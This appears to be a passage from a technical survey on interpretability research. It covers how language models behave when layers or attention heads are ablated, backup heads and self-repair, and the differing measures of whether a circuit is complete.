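The strongest evidence against general redundancy comes from tests of particular skills. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. Deleting layer 23 of the Qwen model, or layer 15 or 18 of the Llama model, cut accuracy on maths problems by 60–80%. The Qwen model still wrote fluently. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the most damaging deletions cut accuracy by only 10–30%. The same layers were critical to maths in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of the models, so the dependence seems to arise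 in pre-training.

Maths problems may simply be a harsher test of deleting layers, because the model has to write a long solution and small errors accumulate. If a deletion adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 5,000-token solution has less than a 1% chance of avoiding such a mistake, even though the deletion would be barely noticeable on ordinary text. This may partly explain the results of *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with layers removed. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, declined only gradually. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which requires thousands of tokens of reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply after one layer was removed and was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. A smaller reasoning model with one layer missing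 often repeated the same checks or deductions until it ran out of space.

But accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 prompts like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops in accuracy, even though the model didn't have to write out a long solution. Accumulated errors also don't explain why deleting layer 23 of the Qwen model is so much worse than deleting most other layers.

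Without that layer, the instruction-tuned Qwen model also made many more mistakes in closing parentheses in computer code, so the layer isn't specific to mathematics. By contrast, most deletions hardly worsened summaries of news articles. Summarising may be easier to do passably, or it may use mechanisms that are more spread out.

Shrestha and colleagues also tried to repair models that had lost a quarter of their layers by training them on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K's practice problems. Llama's accuracy on the test problems had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% after the deletions, and the training raised it to 51.5%. Qwen's had fallen from 89.4% to 2.1%, and it recovered to 65.2%. The remaining layers could evidently do much of the task, but only after further training.

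The way researchers score a model can hide this kind of damage. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU in different ways. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities the models gave to the available answers, but deleting middle and late layers also caused substantial losses when the models had to write their answers. Many claims that language models can do without their deeper layers rely on tests that compare probabilities.

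Song and colleagues also found that deleting certain single layers of Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. One of these was layer 35, the model's last. When they removed that layer's 32 heads one at a time, accuracy fell little or not at all for most heads, but by around 60 points for some. A search for parts whose removal lowers accuracy would easily find the latter heads.

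Song and colleagues call these last-layer heads reasoning heads, which goes beyond the evidence. No layer follows the last one, so a head there can affect later reasoning only through the token the model writes. Removing it might spoil the form of the text without affecting the underlying calculation. Similarly, a layer can appear critical to arithmetic without doing anything specific to it. Zero ablation also removes the layer's average output, and the model can fail if later layers rely on that average.

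### From the average token to one behaviour

The maths results are examples of a general gap in the argument. Suppose that a behaviour occurs at a share p of all tokens, and that a deletion changes a share d of all predictions. Knowing only these two numbers, we can say that the share of the behaviour that has changed is

at most d ÷ p, or 100% if d is larger than p.

A deletion that changes 5% of a model's predictions could abolish a behaviour that accounts for 1% of them, while changing only about 4% of the rest. To be sure that at least 90% of that behaviour survives, the deletion must change no more than 0.1% of all predictions. The smallest change in the range Lad and colleagues report is 5%, fifty times that limit. Their averages are compatible with the complete loss of any behaviour found at fewer than one token in twenty, and sentences like those in the IOI task are far rarer. They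 acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular classes of token.

Agreement on the top token can also overstate a model's robustness. A deletion could cut GPT-2 small's logit difference on the IOI task from 3.56 to 0.1, removing most of the measured behaviour, and the model would still rank the right name first.

The TriviaQA results are ambiguous in the same way, at a smaller scale. The small, even drops in performance could mean that each fact is spread over many layers. But each deletion could also have completely erased a few facts, different ones each time, as with the images in the ResNet lesion study. Telling these apart would require measuring the model's confidence on each question after each deletion, to see whether it falls slightly on most questions or collapses on a few.

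Lad and colleagues examined one narrow prediction, whether the next token is the ending "-ing". They selected neurons that raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens and trained simple classifiers to predict the ending from the neurons' activity. Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. This would happen whether the neurons were noisy copies of each other or responded to different verbs. A classifier can also show what information the neurons carry, but not whether the model could still predict the ending if some of them were removed.

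A second difficulty is that these experiments remove whole layers, whereas circuits are made up of heads, neurons or features. If a behaviour depends on one head in each of layers 5, 7 and 10, with no substitutes, deleting layer 6 might leave it unharmed because layer 6 was never part of the circuit. If layer 7 instead contains two heads that do the same job, deleting the layer removes both and destroys the behaviour, even though the model could have lost either one without harm. So the effect of deleting a layer doesn't show whether a circuit has substitutes.

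Deleting parts one at a time also shows little about what happens when several are deleted together. In the IOI study, for example, the model could lose any one of the later MLP blocks but not all of them. Swapping blocks or deleting runs of layers likewise does far more harm than changing single layers, either because no duplicate remains or because too many different small contributions are missing.

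Csordás and colleagues provide direct evidence that something like circuits exists within these robust models. They subtracted a single layer's contribution from the input of one later layer and left everything else unchanged. The effects were concentrated in a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, the pairs that stood out resembled known mechanisms such as induction heads, which work across several layers and tokens. The late layers therefore tend to be independent of one another, but with strong exceptions, and researchers who search for circuits are looking for such exceptions.

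### What the first two premises can claim

The evidence supports a narrower version of the first premise. Many language models still make most of the same predictions on ordinary text after one middle layer is deleted or two neighbouring layers are swapped. Deleting the first layer or a long run of layers generally does much more damage, and deleting some single layers ruins a model's arithmetic or programming but leaves it fluent.

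The second premise is right that a model's late layers often depend only weakly on each other, and averaging within groups of similar layers plausibly explains why extra depth helps. But the premise is about behaviours, and the evidence on those is mixed. Factual recall could be widely shared among layers, while arithmetic in the models tested depends heavily on a few layers. Experiments on whole layers cannot show that a particular behaviour has several routes through the network. To show that, researchers have to remove the specific heads or neurons that produce the behaviour and test whether others can produce it instead.

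## Dormant backups and self-repair

When researchers remove the attention heads that produce a behaviour, other components often compensate for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. This supports the third premise, but only some of the repair comes from dormant backups.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

The first detailed example comes from the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found three name-mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. Since most classes of heads in the circuit had several members, they checked for missing name movers by ablating all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads that directly affect the logits and found that heads with little influence before the ablation now contributed most of the logit difference. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers", using a cut-off of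 2% of the logit difference that they describe as arbitrary.

In the intact model, four of the eight heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name much as the name movers do, but with little effect on the result. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, so they barely favour one over the other. One favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The two negative name movers normally make the right name less likely. After the ablation, both did so less, and one began to favour "Mary". Stronger support from some heads and weaker opposition from others therefore limited the drop to 5%.

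The backups carry much of the behaviour once the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had taught GPT-2 to work around missing heads.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers resample-ablate the layer and let the change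 affect all later layers.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called the increase in the later attention layer's contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. For ablations in the middle of the model, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

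This refutes dropout as a general explanation, though dropout may still strengthen the effect in GPT-2. It is also unclear why a model would learn to protect against losing a layer, since this never happens in normal use and the protection seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break a component and so produce a "natural dropout". Self-repair might also be a by-product of mechanisms that serve other purposes.

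### How to measure self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. For each head they computed

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

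Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some repair when removed. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the removal, and the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that self-repair is incomplete. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so a search will usually still find them even if repair hides much of their effect. This is less reassuring for narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete. In the IOI study, for instance, a search based only on the total effect of removing the name movers might have missed both them and their backups. Wang and colleagues found both because they measured direct effects.

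### Repair without a replacement

Some self-repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula gives

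change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the repair in the earlier example.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. They treat the figure as only a rough indication.

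Repair can also come from components that normally suppress an answer. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, leaving a net effect of 0.3x. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

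Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They often traced a large part of it to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons varied between prompts, so a circuit that listed them all would be long. Some attention heads suppress answers too, by attending to the name or word the model is about to predict and lowering its logit.

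Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributes on the IOI task. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result exactly:

fall in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − net response of other components − effect of normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.14 from normalisation. The remaining 0.51 came from other components, so only about half of the repair could have come from backups.

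Gupta and colleagues removed a contribution of 0.5 logits from Pythia models of different sizes and found that larger models repaired less of the loss. The 410-million-parameter model ended up 0.05 logits above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended up 0.38 below. One reason is that the smaller model had about 1.1 logits of suppression to release, compared with 0.2 in the larger one.

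The large model still had useful backups. In another test, the researchers removed 0.85 logits from it, and its score fell by 0.58. When they also prevented the backup heads from responding, the score fell by 0.88. If other tasks show the same trend, removing one part at a time will mislead researchers less in large models than the GPT-2 small results suggest. So far the evidence comes from IOI sentences built from templates.

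### Whether the backups are really dormant

Ahmad and colleagues object to the idea that backups switch on after an ablation. They studied models judging whether a statement is true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect. They varied the strength of these neurons' signal, rather than deleting it, between 1, its normal value, and −1, its value for the opposite answer. At 0, the signal carried no information about which answer was right.

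If a backup were a switch, its contribution should stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then jump. Instead, the contributions of most downstream units followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × signal strength

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of them had a negative slope, meaning they oppose the main signal. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only releases opposition already present in the intact model.

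This is good evidence against a special emergency mechanism, but it does not show that every backup is active beforehand. A unit that contributes 0.5 on its own and has a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing when the signal is at normal strength and 0.5 when the signal is gone. It follows the straight line exactly, yet it is a fully dormant backup. We therefore still have to measure whether a unit's normal contribution is close to zero.

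Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues examined, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's study. The difference in method may account for some of this gap, because deleting a signal often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing it with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

A head can also be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers move names in more general text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names on the IOI task too. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers, which come earlier, usually act first and remove it. This would explain why the model has backups without assuming that training prepared it for damage.

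It remains unclear what activates backup heads and which heads have backups. When Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from only the backup heads' input, the backups hardly responded, so the change that activates them seems to reach them through other components. Rushing and Nanda note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have backups, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

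### How redundancy distorts importance scores

Ablating every component separately takes a lot of compute in a large model, so many circuit searches estimate importance from gradients. Redundancy can distort these estimates too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this happens inside a single attention head.

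An attention head computes a score for each position and then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and contain the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we suppress the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we suppress both scores, which moves the weight to the third position.

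The gradient has the same blind spot. Let s be the weights, and let g be how strongly the model's output responds to each weight. The gradient for the score at position j is

s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

If g is the same at every position with substantial attention weight, the gradient nearly vanishes because it depends on differences in g between those positions. Components that helped direct the head's attention there then look unimportant. With the thresholds that Edin and colleagues chose, this happened an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

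They compare the problem to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal, the prisoner would still die if one soldier were stopped, so each looks innocent when considered alone. Their correction estimates the effect of changing several scores together. They acknowledge that this is the right quantity only if the change being studied would affect all of those scores. If it would affect just one, the small individual effect is correct.

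*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports an error in the opposite direction. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to sort numbers and ranked their 20 components by the size of the gradients for their weights. The ranking agreed poorly with ablating one component at a time. Some early heads had large gradients, but removing one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

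Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times greater than the individual results predict. But 14 is the ratio of the joint drop to the average single drop, and removing several components would do more damage than removing one even if each simply contributed its own share. In one of the ten training runs, the single drops averaged 9 points and the joint drop was 14 points, which gives no sign of redundancy. Another run provides much stronger evidence, because single removals did no harm on average while joint removal lowered accuracy by 73 points, to zero.

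Ye concludes that gradients overrate these heads. That conclusion assumes that a head's true importance is the effect of removing it alone. But the gradients ranked the heads more accurately than single ablations did if the goal is to find which heads the model needs as a group.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Removing a part may do less damage than expected for several reasons, each with different consequences for a circuit. In the table, the intact model scores 4 on some behaviour, and A and B are two of its parts.

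| Case | Score without A | Score without B | Score without both | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with dormant backup B | 4 | 4 | 0 | B contributes almost nothing until A is gone |
| Two active copies | 4 | 4 | 0 | Both send the signal in the intact model, and a later step needs only one |
| Parts that each add a share | 2 | 2 | 0 | The separate losses add up to the joint loss |
| Artefact of normalisation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | The apparent repair disappears if the scaling factor is held fixed |

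Removal alone can't distinguish a perfect dormant backup from an active copy. We also have to check whether the suspected backup's output grows when the main component is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

The last row comes from a residual stream with two dimensions, (4, 3), where the first number is the score and the second is unrelated to it. A and B each add 1 to the score, and normalisation always rescales the stream to its original length of 5. Removing A leaves (3, 3), which is rescaled to about (3.5, 3.5). Removing both leaves (2, 3), which is rescaled to about (2.8, 4.2). The joint loss of 1.2 is greater than the sum of the two separate losses, about 0.5 each, even though neither part responds to the other. Extra damage from joint removal is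 therefore not proof of a backup. If the scaling factor were held fixed, the score would be 3 without A, 3 without B and 2 without both, so the joint loss would equal the sum of the separate losses.

When a head suppresses less after another component is removed, it offsets part of the loss without taking over that component's job. Removing the suppressing head from the intact model would raise the score.

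Real components often combine these patterns. When two active copies both write to the residual stream, each usually adds a measurable share, because the stream is a sum. They can completely mask each other's effects only if a later step saturates, so that a second copy of the signal makes no difference. Mueller (2024) wrote in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The attention cases that Edin and colleagues found come close, although in those cases a single head reads the same information from two positions in the text.

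### Do idle parts belong in an explanation?

Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment and either would have broken it, the breakage is overdetermined. The bottle would still break if one throw were removed, yet it would be strange to say that neither rock broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would otherwise have broken it a moment later, philosophers call this preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, with the name movers corresponding to Suzy's rock and the backups to Billy's.

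This comparison supports leaving dormant backups out of the explanation. A backup head that adds nothing to "Mary" did not produce it, just as Billy's rock did not break the bottle. A list of heads that could have produced a completion does not explain how GPT-2 small completed a particular sentence. Such a list would also have no obvious end, because different ablations can bring in different components. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, so some of the responses may be weak evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

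The argument for including backups is that people want to use explanations to predict what will happen when they change a model. Someone who disabled the three name movers to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences correctly would find that 95% of the logit difference remained. They could not have predicted this from an explanation that named only those heads.

Mueller gives another reason not to accept gaps for the sake of a manageable search. Some kinds of features may be encoded redundantly more often than others, so a method that misses redundant causes would give a biased picture of the model as well as an incomplete one. Mueller adds that most circuit searches apply a cut-off and treat components with small measured effects as non-causes, so they can miss partial causes even if effects in neural networks come in degrees.

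McGrath and colleagues leave open whether to attribute the model's answer to the layer that produces it or to the circuits that would compensate if that layer were lost. Which attribution is right depends on the purpose of the explanation.

Researchers can leave an idle part out of an account of how the model normally handles IOI sentences, but they have to check that it contributes nothing, and several of the backup name movers were already copying "Mary" to a small extent. The same omission leaves a gap when researchers want to predict what happens after someone edits or damages the model. If two copies are both active, a circuit that names only one of them misdescribes even the normal run.

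Whether a circuit should include the backup name movers also depends on the inputs it is meant to explain. These heads move names in other text, so a circuit for name-moving in general has to include them, though a circuit for the IOI templates arguably does not. Researchers can use ablation to show that a head is able to take over, but they need to test more varied prompts to learn whether it ever does so in an undamaged model.

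## What it means for a circuit to be complete

Researchers use "completeness" for several measurements, which can give different results for the same circuit. Some involve disabling parts of the model, so an omitted backup head can count as a gap even if it does nothing in the intact model. Others add up the influences on the output in a normal run, so omitting a dormant backup makes no difference.

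### Matching the model under damage

The most demanding measure comes from the IOI study. Wang and colleagues write M for the model, C for the circuit and F for the average logit difference. For a set K of heads in the circuit, they define

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The first term is the circuit's score when it runs alone with K ablated. The second is the whole model's score with only K ablated. A circuit is complete if the gap is small for every K, so an ablation that breaks the circuit should also break the model.

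Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself. If C is one of these circuits and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of C, but the model still succeeds using the other circuit, so the gap is as large as the full score.

Two simpler tests are special cases of this one. If K is empty, the gap is the difference between the circuit and the full model, which is what faithfulness measures. If K is the whole circuit, the gap shows how much of the behaviour remains after the circuit is removed.

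A circuit can match the model perfectly on this measure and still be missing parts. If it omits one head that always adds 1 to the logit difference and another that always subtracts 1, its score still equals the model's, even though both heads are active in every run. The measure also can't detect gaps among parts that stay switched on throughout, as the MLP blocks did in the IOI study.

The whole model always passes the completeness test, so Wang and colleagues also required circuits to be minimal. For every head in the circuit, there must be some set K such that ablating the head still changes the circuit's score after K has been ablated. All 26 heads passed, each changing the score by at least 1% of the full logit difference. The completeness criterion has no such threshold. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on LessWrong, describes the parallel requirement for faithfulness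 as "small (for some definition of small)".

### Removing the circuit

It is much cheaper to ablate the whole circuit once and see how much of the behaviour is left. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express the result as a ratio:

completeness = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full score − score with everything ablated)

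A perfect circuit gets 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing everything. If removing the circuit does no damage, the ratio is 1. The same formula measures faithfulness if we replace the score without the circuit by the score of the circuit alone, in which case a perfect circuit gets 1.

Subtracting the fully ablated score makes different kinds of ablation easier to compare. Suppose two parts each add 2 to a logit difference of 4, and the circuit contains only one of them. Mean ablation of the circuit's part removes its contribution and leaves 2. Mean-ablating both parts leaves 0, so the ratio is (2 − 0) ÷ (4 − 0) = 0.5. If we instead replace the part's output with its output on a sentence with the names swapped, it contributes −2 and the total falls to 0. The behaviour seems to have vanished, but ablating both parts this way gives −4, so the ratio is (0 − (−4)) ÷ (4 − (−4)),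 which is also 0.5.

Arora and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as when it continues "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness. The completeness score means that removing these neurons almost eliminated the behaviour, which should have survived if many other neurons could take over. This is some evidence against widespread redundancy among neurons, at least for sentences built from four simple templates.

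But a circuit with large gaps can also do well on the removal test. When a behaviour depends on a chain of steps, removing any one of them destroys it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models distinguish living from non-living things. In every model, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges left less than a tenth of the behaviour, although the circuits that could reproduce it were often large. Those 20 edges would nearly pass the removal test despite lacking much of what the behaviour needs.

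Removal also works if the circuit consists of components that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore measure the damage to other tasks too. Their "kill" score is 1 minus the removal ratio, with outputs from a contrasting prompt as the replacement values. They then compute

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

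The net score is a circuit's kill score on its own task, capped at 1, minus its kill score on other tasks, where any improvement counts as 0. A circuit with a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and 0.7 on every other task therefore gets a net score of 0.2. Neither score shows whether the circuit can perform the task alone, so faithfulness is reported as well.

### A worked example

Consider a model with four components, each of which is on or off, and let its score be

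(A1 and A2) + (A3 or A4)

The first bracket is worth 1 if A1 and A2 are both on, and the second is worth 1 if at least one of A3 and A4 is on. The model scores 2 when intact and 0 with everything ablated. A1 and A2 are two necessary steps, while A3 and A4 can replace each other.

| Circuit | Score alone | Score left after removal | Removal ratio | Largest gap for any K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
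| A1, A3, A4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A1, A2, A3} is perfectly faithful, but A4 still scores 1 when the circuit is removed. Removing K = {A3} from both the circuit and the model lowers the circuit's score to 1, while the model's stays at 2 because A4 compensates for A3.

The circuit {A1, A3, A4} passes the removal test perfectly, since A2 scores nothing by itself. But without A2 the circuit scores only 1, so it fails to match the model even when K is empty. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test without matching the model under damage.

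One might hope to solve this by requiring a circuit to pass both the faithfulness and removal tests. In this model, only the full set of four components does so. But now consider a model with three components whose score is

A1 and (A2 or A3)

The circuit {A1, A2} scores 1 on its own, the same as the full model. Removing the circuit from the model leaves only A3, which can't work without A1, so the score falls to 0. The circuit gets perfect results on both tests even though it omits A3, an exact substitute for A2. The omission affects the comparison only when K = {A2} is removed from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then scores 0 and the model still scores 1.

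In a language model, A1 could be an early head that supplies both a main component and its backup. Researchers who checked only faithfulness and removal could then declare a circuit complete without finding the backup.

### How the IOI circuit did

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues first chose some subsets at random and then ablated whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Every gap was small. They then searched greedily, choosing heads for K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full logit difference of 3.56. (It is a coincidence that the circuit's faithfulness is also 87%.)

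The good results for random subsets are weak evidence of completeness. Suppose a gap appears only if K contains five particular heads and leaves out five others. A random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting these conditions, so the ten random subsets the researchers plotted would together have about a 1% chance of revealing the gap. The class ablations are more informative because they test for a specific kind of substitute. The circuit did well on them partly because the researchers had already found the backup name movers and added them.

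A smaller circuit had half as many heads and left out the backups and the negative name movers, among others. Its score was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it was the better circuit by faithfulness alone. But it was incomplete, because the full model did much better than the smaller circuit when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both. The extra heads in the larger circuit closed these gaps, which researchers knew to look for, but did little for the worst case, since the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

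The greedy result shows that the 26-head circuit can't be relied on to predict what GPT-2 small will do after arbitrary ablations. It is hard to say how seriously this undermines the explanation, because there is no agreed standard for how large a good explanation's worst gap may be. Most of the subsets the greedy search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, and Wang and colleagues left them for future work. Ablating such a mixture may also put the model into states that no sentence would produce.

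### Adding up influence

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which explain a model's output on a single prompt. The nodes are mostly learned features, patterns of activity that researchers can often label with a concept. These features reproduce the model's internal activity only approximately, so the graph also contains error nodes for the remainder. Each edge's weight estimates how much one node influences another.

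A completeness score then measures how much of this influence comes from known sources. As *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains, it is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

completeness = Σ (influence of node × explained share of its input) ÷ Σ (influence of node)

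The replacement score is stricter because it counts only the influence that researchers can trace from the tokens to the output without meeting an error node. Suppose a chain runs from a token through two features to the output, and each node after the token gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8 because every node has the same explained share. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but replacement would fall to about 0.11.

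Computing these scores doesn't require ablation. The graph contains only features that are active on the prompt, so the scores can't show whether the behaviour would persist after an intervention.

The standard graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph could have a high completeness score without explaining why a head attended to one word instead of another. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers' attention, and such a graph would miss this step. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents an extension by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that adds nodes for attention, which may explain some of what the standard graphs miss.

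In a joint review of attribution graphs by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that errors are often too common for them to trace the important circuits. The review also describes an attempt to improve the features for GPT-2 by training them further, so that a model running on the features alone would make predictions closer to the original's. The distance between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, a measure of how much of the model's computation can be traced, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

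A higher completeness score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative graph either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compares features that describe whole turns of a conversation with features that describe single tokens. In one conversation, a model went from refusing requests to complying and finally to producing repetitive nonsense. The turn-level graph traced the nonsense back to a feature for jailbreak prompts. The token-level graph traced it to features for chemical names and JSON, which didn't explain it. Yet the turn-level graphs had lower completeness scores on average. This one conversation was hand-picked, but it illustrates that the score measures how much influence comes from features, whether or not those features explain the behaviour.

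### Scores that run in opposite directions

Readers can't tell from the word "completeness" alone whether a high score is good:

| Source | Name of the score | What it measures | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Incompleteness | Gap between circuit and model after the same damage | 0 |
| Arora and colleagues | Completeness | Share of the behaviour left after removing the circuit | 0 |
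| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Kill | Share of the behaviour lost after removing the circuit | 1 |
| *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* | Completeness | Share of influence that comes from features or tokens | 1 |

A completeness score of 0.95 would be excellent for an attribution graph, but for one of Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits it would mean that removing the circuit had hardly any effect.

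Some papers use "completeness" to mean something else. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a study of image models, describes it as the requirement that every node in a circuit be necessary, and tests it by ablating neurons outside the circuit. The IOI study ablated the components outside the circuit to test faithfulness instead. Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" in a second sense, for a method of scoring neurons that keeps the total score the same from layer to layer.

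Even scores for attribution graphs are not always comparable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a version of the score for simplified graphs, in which researchers have grouped features with similar meanings. Only grouped features count as explained, so leaving an influential feature out of the groups lowers the score even though the model and its features have not changed.

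### How the experiment affects the score

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the model. The completeness tests that involve damage use the same ablations, so there is no reason to expect them to be more stable. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that go into such a test and found that seven earlier studies each combined them differently.

One of their examples shows why there may be no single correct choice. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly which algorithm it used. At each position, it computed the fraction of characters so far that were "x". One edge gave an attention head positional information that was the same for every input.

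Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so a circuit without the edge works perfectly and is complete. Zero ablation destroys the information, which makes the edge essential and the same circuit incomplete. Three automatic search methods used or approximated resample ablation, but researchers had judged their results by the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods seemed to make mistakes on this model. All three were perfect when judged by the resample-ablation circuit.

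More recent work has found similar effects in models trained on text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits than activation patching, which uses outputs from a contrasting prompt. Patching made it easier to get good scores, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. This is probably because two contrasting prompts share most of their content. Patching hardly changes the components that carry this shared content, so a circuit can omit them and still score well. An average over more varied text removes more of that content, so the circuit has to include the components that carry it.

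Even the circuits found with mean ablation did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with others that are equivalent according to the explanation. The study calls the loss from using the simpler test "not so bad", but this is a judgement about what is good enough for its purposes.

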